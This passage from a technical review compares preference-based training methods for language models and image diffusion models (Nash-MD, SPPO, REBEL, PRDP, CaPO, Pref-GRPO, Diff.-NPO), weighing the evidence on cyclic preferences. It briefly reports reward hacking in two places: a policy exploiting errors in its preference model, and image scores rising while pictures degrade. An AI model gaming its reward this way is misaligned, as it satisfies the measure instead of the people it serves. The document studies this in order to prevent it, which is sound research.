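Munos and colleagues compared language models trained with a preference model to ones trained with a reward model on TL;DR. They trained the preference and reward models, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the preference model agreed with people about 78% of the time and the reward model about 76%.

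They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps each. One maximised the reward model's score. Another used self-play with the preference model. Several used Nash-MD, in which the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the starting model, and one trained only against the starting model. PaLM 2, a large Google model, judged 2,000 comparisons for every pair of policies. Some of the results were:

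| Policy | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against reward-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| Self-play | 98.3% | 48.9% |
| Nash-MD, 12.5% starting model | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, 25% starting model | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, 75% starting model | 96.5% | 28.4% |
| Trained against starting model only | 94.3% | 14.8% |

Win rates against a weak fixed reference can be a poor guide to how policies compare with each other. In the middle column, nearly every policy beats the starting model at least 96% of the time, and the reward-trained policy has the highest win rate. But it loses to the best Nash-MD policy in about six out of ten comparisons.

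The policy trained only against the starting model lost to every other trained policy, and it did worse than they did even against the starting model. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit errors in the preference model that appear when the opponent never changes.

The comparison between self-play and reward training comes closest to isolating the effect of a preference model, because both used a simple policy gradient. On the training objective, which used the preference model from training as the judge and included the divergence penalty, self-play won 74.1% of the time. That advantage did not carry over with PaLM 2 as an independent judge, where the two policies tied. Self-play won 48.9% of the time, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points.

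The best Nash-MD policy clearly beat the reward-trained policy, but this doesn't show that preference cycles were responsible. Its reward came from a different source than the baseline's, and it trained against a different opponent than self-play uses. The divergence penalties also differed, and Munos and colleagues did not tune all the settings. They present the experiment as a demonstration of their method and say that it can't establish which approach is better.

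The full published table of win rates for 14 policies contains two cycles of three policies each. In one, the reward-trained policy beats self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats a running average of past parameters 51.2% of the time, and that average beats the reward-trained policy 51.0% of the time. In the other, an evenly mixed Nash-MD policy replaces the running average, and two of the three win rates are 50.1%.

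These majorities are all within the margin of error, so chance could easily have produced both cycles. The other 362 of the 364 possible sets of three are consistent. The Nash-MD policy with 12.5% of the starting model beats all 13 others, which makes it a Condorcet winner among these policies. As in the tournament that Xu and colleagues ran, there is no clear sign of cycles between whole models, although cycles on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

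### One optimiser with different preference models

Huang and colleagues, who proposed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, ran a larger experiment in 2026. They trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters for three rounds of SPPO, the self-play method that fits each output separately. In every round, the policy generated five answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimated how often each answer would beat the others. The researchers varied only the preference model.

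They also tested a version of the hybrid model whose two parts change in importance during training. The table gives win rates against an early version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard after the third round. The policy's initial win rate was 29.9%.

| Source of preferences | Built on Gemma 2B | Built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 40.9% | 43.7% |
| General Preference Model | 42.1% | 41.2% |
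| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 46.8% | 44.7% |

The largest difference, from 40.9% to 46.8%, comes from two changes. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with the hybrid added 2.7 points, and changing the weights during training added the other 3.2. Only the 2.7 points could reflect the benefit of representing cycles, and even that is uncertain because the hybrid also differs from a reward model in other ways.

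Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with the General Preference Model is another way to represent cyclic preferences without changing the optimiser. This raised the Arena-Hard score by 1.2 points with the Gemma models and lowered it by 2.5 with the Llama models. Both differences could easily be due to chance, because Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and each score therefore has a standard error of about two points, before counting any variation between training runs.

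Results on other benchmarks are just as mixed. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the General Preference Model was 0.2 points ahead of Bradley-Terry with Gemma and 0.6 ahead with Llama. On MT-Bench, it was about 0.4 points behind with both. The hybrid with fixed weights gained 2.9 points over Bradley-Terry on AlpacaEval with Gemma, but almost nothing with Llama.

The changing weights provide a more interesting clue. In round t, the score for one answer against another is:

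(1 + λ/√t) · difference in reward + (1 − λ/√t) · cyclic score

Huang and colleagues set λ to 1. The weights are then:

| Round | Weight on reward | Weight on cyclic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The method with the best Arena-Hard results gives the cyclic score no weight in the first round and less than half its normal weight in the last. The first round is effectively ordinary scalar-reward training with the hybrid's reward, although the doubled weight makes predicted preferences more extreme.

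With the Gemma models, this first round reached 36.7% on Arena-Hard, compared with 32.9% for Bradley-Terry. Cyclic preferences during policy training cannot explain the 3.8-point lead, because the policy received none. Perhaps the hybrid learned a better reward because its vectors fit some of the data, or perhaps the doubled weight helped. Including the cyclic score from the start gave 39.3%, so it may have helped too. But with the Llama models, Bradley-Terry was slightly ahead of both hybrids after the first round.

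Huang and colleagues also tried negative values of λ, which emphasise the cyclic score early in training. With λ = −1, the first round uses the cyclic score alone. The final AlpacaEval score was 38.7%, compared with 40.6% for fixed weights and 41.9% for λ = 1. They interpret this as a benefit of learning broad differences in quality before finer, cyclic ones. A simpler explanation is that the reward is more reliable than the cyclic score, so training works better when the reward has more weight, and the results are consistent with both explanations.

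A larger policy, Gemma 2 9B, reached 52.2% on AlpacaEval with the hybrid and changing weights, and 48.8% with a Bradley-Terry model. This test has a similar limitation, because without a hybrid with fixed weights it can't show how much of the difference came from the preference model and how much from the changing weights.

Huang and colleagues tested their choice of judge. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 88% of 500 pairs of answers, and three different GPT models ranked the training methods in the same order. But AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each compare every policy with one fixed opponent. A round-robin tournament would compare the policies with each other and need only a modest amount of extra evaluation. The researchers could also use the preference model to count cycles in the training data, where the five answers to each prompt form ten sets of three. If the model predicted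 few cycles, there would be little cyclic preference to learn, and any gains would need another explanation.

### Later uses of relative-reward regression

It is unclear whether anyone has since trained a language model by combining REBEL's regression with a preference model. Other work has developed the regression while keeping a scalar reward. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) adapts REBEL to cases where preferences during use differ from those in the training data. It treats the learned reward as a noisy version of an unknown reward function underlying the annotators' preferences. This assumption allows for errors in the scores but rules out cycles in the annotators' true preferences.

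Moonshot trained its Kimi models with a related loss that also relied on ordinary rewards. Such rewards are sufficient for problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, because a correct answer beats a wrong one and preferences cannot form a cycle.

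## Evidence from image generators

Relative-reward regression requires the change in each output's log-probability, which for text is a simple sum over tokens. Most image generators have no equally simple sum for a finished picture, so researchers first have to describe the generator as a policy.

### Denoising steps as actions

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, often over 50 steps. At each step, a neural network predicts a slightly cleaner image, and the sampler draws the next image from a bell curve centred on that prediction. These draws are the actions. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, write the log-probability of the whole path from noise to picture as:

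ln π(path | x) = constant − Σ ‖zₖ₋₁ − m(zₖ, x)‖² / (2σₖ²)

Here zₖ is the image with k steps left, m is the centre of the bell curve, and σₖ is its width. The constant is the same for the old and new policies, so it cancels from their ratio. The change in a path's log-probability is the sum of the changes at each step, so if an update raises the log-probability of each of 50 steps by 0.1, the path becomes about 148 times as likely.

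Many paths can end in the same picture, and computing the picture's probability would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them, so these methods treat the path as the output. In theory this does little harm. The reward depends only on the finished picture, so the ideal update multiplies the probability of every path to that picture, and therefore the picture's total probability, by the same factor. A real generator can't match the ideal update exactly, because it always starts from the same distribution of noise.

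Summing the log-probability ratio over the generation steps requires a record of every step, which a fixed dataset of images doesn't include. Diffusion-DPO, a version of DPO for image generators, approximates the sum by adding noise to the finished image and measuring how well the new and old networks predict that noise. If the new network's squared error is smaller, the image has probably become more likely. Training usually checks one randomly chosen noise level at a time, which takes little compute but gives a high-variance estimate of the ratio.

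A consistency model generates a picture in a few steps instead of the usual 50. It learns to predict the finished picture from any stage of denoising, so it can remove most of the noise at once, add some back, and repeat. The log-probability ratio is then a sum of only a few terms.

### REBEL with an aesthetic score

In REBEL's image experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a latent consistency model, which works on compressed images, to generate pictures of 45 common animals. The reward came from the LAION aesthetic predictor, which learned from human ratings to score images from 1 to 10.

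"REBEL: Reinforcement Learning via Regressing Relative Rewards" compares REBEL with a clipped policy gradient that it calls PPO, although this baseline has no value network. The two programs differed mainly in their loss, so this experiment isolates the effect of the objective better than the one on summarisation. Because the baseline had no value network, REBEL couldn't save memory here by omitting one.

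Over three random seeds, REBEL's reward rose faster early in training and ended at about the same level as the baseline's. Both methods turned plain pictures into artistic drawings, the kind of image the predictor scores highest. Gao and colleagues also noticed lusher backgrounds in REBEL's pictures. But they measured success with the same score they trained on, so the experiment shows how quickly the regression can raise a reward, not whether people would prefer the results.

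The experiment is no evidence about intransitive preferences, because the predictor gives each image a single score.

### Reward differences over many prompts

Deng and colleagues published a very similar regression, Proximal Reward Difference Prediction (PRDP), in February 2024, shortly before REBEL. Let h₀ be the same difference in log-probability changes as h, but measured from the original pretrained model instead of the current policy. The loss for a pair of images is:

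[h₀ − (r(x, y) − r(x, y')) / β]²

Both images come from a recent copy of the policy, and training uses every pair in a batch, so 16 images for one prompt give 120 pairs. Because the starting point of h₀ is fixed, a single perfect fit would solve the usual reward objective with penalty β, whereas REBEL approaches its target in smaller steps.

The basic loss was unstable. In one run, the pictures of a deer soon turned into noise. Deng and colleagues fixed this by clipping, as in PPO. They clipped each denoising step's log-probability ratio to a set range around its value at sampling, and trained on the larger of the clipped and unclipped losses.

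Gao and colleagues, by contrast, present the lack of clipping as one of REBEL's advantages. The two results are compatible, since REBEL measures changes from the current policy and its image generator took only a few steps. Still, the deer pictures are evidence that some forms of squared loss on reward differences are unstable.

On 45 animal prompts, PRDP scored slightly higher than DDPO, an established policy-gradient method for diffusion models. With one reward model, HPSv2, the average score rose from 0.286 to 0.340 with DDPO and 0.347 with PRDP. With another, PickScore, it rose from 0.218 to 0.266 with DDPO and 0.270 with PRDP.

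The difference was much larger when Deng and colleagues trained on more than 100,000 prompts. PRDP remained stable and produced better pictures for unseen prompts, while DDPO failed. DDPO reduces noise by keeping a record of past rewards for each prompt. That record would have been nearly useless here, because training drew 64 prompts in each of 1,000 rounds and the average prompt came up less than once. PRDP uses pairs of images for the same prompt, so the second image provides a baseline without needing past rewards. This may explain much of PRDP's advantage. The result is useful evidence for the regression, but both reward models give each image one score, so PRDP was also training towards a ranking.

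### Win rates in place of scores

Two later methods replace the raw score with a win rate, which is a step closer to the self-play reward. Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, generated 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts with the original model. Their method, CaPO, gives each image its average predicted win rate against the other 15:

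R(x, yᵢ) = average of σ(r(x, yᵢ) − r(x, yⱼ)) over the other images yⱼ

The policy then learns to match the difference in R between two images, using a squared loss. If three images have scores of 5, 1 and 0, their average win rates are 99%, 37% and 14%. Raising the top score from 5 to 50 would increase the first win rate by only about one point, so an extreme score can't dominate training.

With a single scorer, this changes the spacing between images but not their order, so no cycle is possible.

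Lee and colleagues also used three scorers: MPS for overall quality, VQAscore for how well the image matches the prompt, and VILA for appearance. The scorers can rank images differently, so their combined preferences could form a cycle. But the method averages each image's win rates over the scorers and a fixed set of opponents into one number. A developer could turn this into a self-play reward by drawing the opponents from the current policy in every round.

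*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws each image's opponents from the current policy. The policy generates a group of images for each prompt, and a pairwise judge picks the better image in every pair. An image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The generator normally follows a deterministic path from noise to image, so the method adds fresh noise at each step to give the actions probabilities.

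Of the image methods discussed here, Pref-GRPO comes closest to Gao and colleagues' proposed extension. Its judge's preferences don't have to fit a single set of scores, so they can be cyclic, and an image's win rate against its group estimates the self-play reward. However, Pref-GRPO uses a clipped policy gradient instead of a regression.

The judge's verdicts also record only which image wins, not how strongly people prefer it. Suppose a, b and c from the worked example were images and the judge always picked the majority's favourite. In a group with one copy of each, all three would tie, so their rewards would provide no signal for changing the policy. The minimax winner for this judge produces each image a third of the time, whereas the minimax winner for the people produces c two thirds of the time.

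Wang and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to prevent reward hacking. Training on scores often leads to this problem, where the score keeps rising while the pictures get worse, for example by becoming unnaturally dark. They attribute it to the way their optimiser, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rescales rewards. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. When all images have nearly the same score, the division turns tiny differences into large ones. Win rates spread from 0 to 1, so Wang and colleagues expect them to avoid the problem.

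That explanation seems incomplete, because GRPO rescales win rates too. Four images with scores of 3.50, 3.51, 3.52 and 3.53 get rewards of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 after rescaling. If a pairwise judge ranks them in the same order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which rescale to the same four rewards. Any benefit must therefore have another cause. Perhaps the pairwise judge is more accurate on similar images, or harder to exploit.

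Wang and colleagues report an overall gain of 5.84% on UniGenBench, a benchmark they built to test how closely images follow detailed prompts. The gains were about 12% on both text rendering and logical reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the images, so the result does not depend on the judge used in training. The result supports pairwise judging, but a judge whose preferences never cycled could have produced the same gain.

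### Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization

In May 2026, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied the idea of a Nash policy directly to diffusion models. They motivate it with rock, paper, scissors and cite May's and Tversky's experiments. Their method, Diff.-NPO, starts from the same exact update as INPO, which keeps each new policy close to both the current policy and the original one. It then replaces INPO's squared loss with a logistic one. For a preferred image y and a rejected image y', the loss is:

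−ln σ(κ · [γ · h₀ + (1 − γ) · h])

As before, h₀ measures changes from the original model and h measures them from the current policy. The number γ sets the balance between the two, and κ, which was 5,000 in the experiments, sets the overall scale. Setting γ = 1 gives online DPO with a fixed reference policy, and γ = 0 gives the iterative DPO that Gao and colleagues used as a baseline for summarisation. Hu and colleagues chose γ = ½.

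On randomly labelled pairs, minimizing the logistic loss fits log odds rather than average win rates. Training would therefore not generally settle at the equilibrium of the game from which Hu and colleagues derive the method. Calandriello and colleagues found the same for online DPO.

#### The judge in training

Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL on prompts from Pick-a-Pic. For each prompt, the current policy generated eight images, each in ten denoising steps. Five automatic scorers (PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward) then ranked the images. Those with the best and worst average ranks became the preferred and rejected images, respectively.

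The majority preferences of five scorers can form a cycle. Suppose two scorers rank three images in the order a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b by three to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. The average ranks are 2.0 for a, 1.8 for b and 2.2 for c. Averaging the ranks removes the cycle and puts b first, although most scorers prefer a to b.

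The order still depends on the other images in the group. An image's average rank reflects its average win rate, across the scorers, against the other seven samples from the current policy. If most of the eight images resembled b, a would come first instead. In this sense the ranking works like a self-play reward, and it could respond to cycles as the policy changes.

Hu and colleagues did not report how often the five scorers' majorities formed cycles. They could have counted the cycles with almost no extra computation, because they already had all the scores and each group of eight images contains only 56 sets of three to check.

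#### Results

The table gives win rates against the original model, averaged over the five scorers. Online DPO used the same eight-image ranking.

| Generator | Test prompts | Online DPO | Diff.-NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic | 74.84% | 78.49% |
| | Parti-Prompts | 71.14% | 72.64% |
| | HPSv2 | 75.83% | 78.86% |
| SDXL | Pick-a-Pic | 74.22% | 77.68% |
| | Parti-Prompts | 72.01% | 77.02% |
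| | HPSv2 | 75.22% | 77.33% |

Diff.-NPO ranked first every time. Its largest gain, five points with SDXL on Parti-Prompts, is too big to be explained by the choice of prompts, since that set has about 1,600. Most of that gain came from the scorers for appearance and general preference. The win rate rose from 76.7% to 85.0% on the aesthetic score and from 79.9% to 86.7% on ImageReward. On CLIP, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, it fell from 47.3% to 45.8%. Both rates are below 50%, so the original model beat each trained model more often than it lost.

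These same five scorers were used to choose the training pairs, so high win rates show that training produced pictures that score well with them. People might judge the pictures differently. Every comparison was also against one fixed opponent, so the results cannot reveal a cycle between policies.

The lead over online DPO is also not evidence that handling cycles helps, since both methods learned from the same kind of ranking. They differed in γ, which also affects how strongly the policy is pulled towards the original model. When training settles, the current and previous policies are the same and h is zero. The loss then pushes the policy in the same direction as online DPO with a scale of γκ, which is 2,500. Hu and colleagues ran online DPO with a scale of 5,000, which gave it a stronger pull towards the original model. Online DPO with a weaker pull might have done just as well.

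They varied γ on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The average ImageReward score was 0.69 at γ = 1, 0.89 at γ = ½, 0.78 at γ = ⅓ and 0.81 at γ = 1/9. They conclude that a balance between the two reference points works best. γ = ½ looks good, but the scores on either side of it don't form a smooth curve, and changing γ at a fixed κ also changes the pull towards the original model.

Generating new images during training seems to have mattered more than the form of the loss. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model, DPO trained on Pick-a-Pic's fixed human choices had an average win rate of 65.1%, about ten points below online DPO. Part of that difference must come from the labels, though, because only online DPO learned from the scorers used in the evaluation.

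### Squared and logistic losses

Hu and colleagues also tested their method with INPO's squared loss in place of the logistic one and report substantially lower win rates on Pick-a-Pic. On CLIP, for example, the win rate was 54.80% with the squared loss and 60.32% with the logistic loss. This seems to count against REBEL, which relies on a squared loss. Gao and colleagues left open whether another loss would work better.

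Hu and colleagues explain this by how the pairs are labeled. INPO's squared loss has the same target for every pair, which works only if opposing votes partly cancel. If 60% of judges prefer one image, the average target is a fifth of the full gap. But when a ranking chooses the winner, the higher-ranked image wins every time, so nothing cancels and the regression target is five times too large.

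REBEL doesn't have this problem when the reward model or preference model gives a number for each pair, because its target is the actual difference in reward. Lee and colleagues' experiments allow a direct comparison. They trained SDXL with DPO's logistic loss, with IPO's squared loss and fixed target, and with CaPO's squared loss and variable target. Each column gives the win rate against the original model, according to the scorer used for training:

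| Loss | MPS | VQAscore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 58.5% | 50.6% | 81.8% |
| Squared, fixed target (IPO) | 56.8% | 51.9% | 76.1% |
| Squared, variable target (CaPO) | 61.1% | 53.2% | 83.1% |

The squared loss with a fixed target did worse than the logistic loss on two of the three scorers, which agrees with Hu and colleagues' result. With a variable target, the squared loss did best on all three. Some of the differences are only one or two points, and the same scorers were again used for both training and evaluation. But REBEL's advantage over iterative DPO on summarisation is consistent with these results. The choice of target seems to matter more than whether the loss is squared or logistic.

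CaPO also raised SDXL's score on GenEval, an automatic test of whether pictures contain the right objects, from 0.55 to 0.59. This is more independent evidence that the images improved, but Lee and colleagues give no GenEval scores for the other two losses.

Image generators may add a difficulty. When training estimates h from one random noise level, the estimate is noisy, and squaring it adds its variance to the loss. This affects the best policy, unlike noise in the target (such as a randomly chosen third output), because the policy can reduce the loss by making its estimates more uniform across noise levels. CaPO did well with such estimates, so the effect can't be decisive, but it is a reason to be careful about applying results from language models to image generators.

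*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) introduces Diffusion LAIR, another recent method that uses more information than which image won. It trains on a list of images for each prompt, using their continuous reward scores. This makes fuller use of a reward model, but a list ordered by one score cannot represent cyclic preferences.
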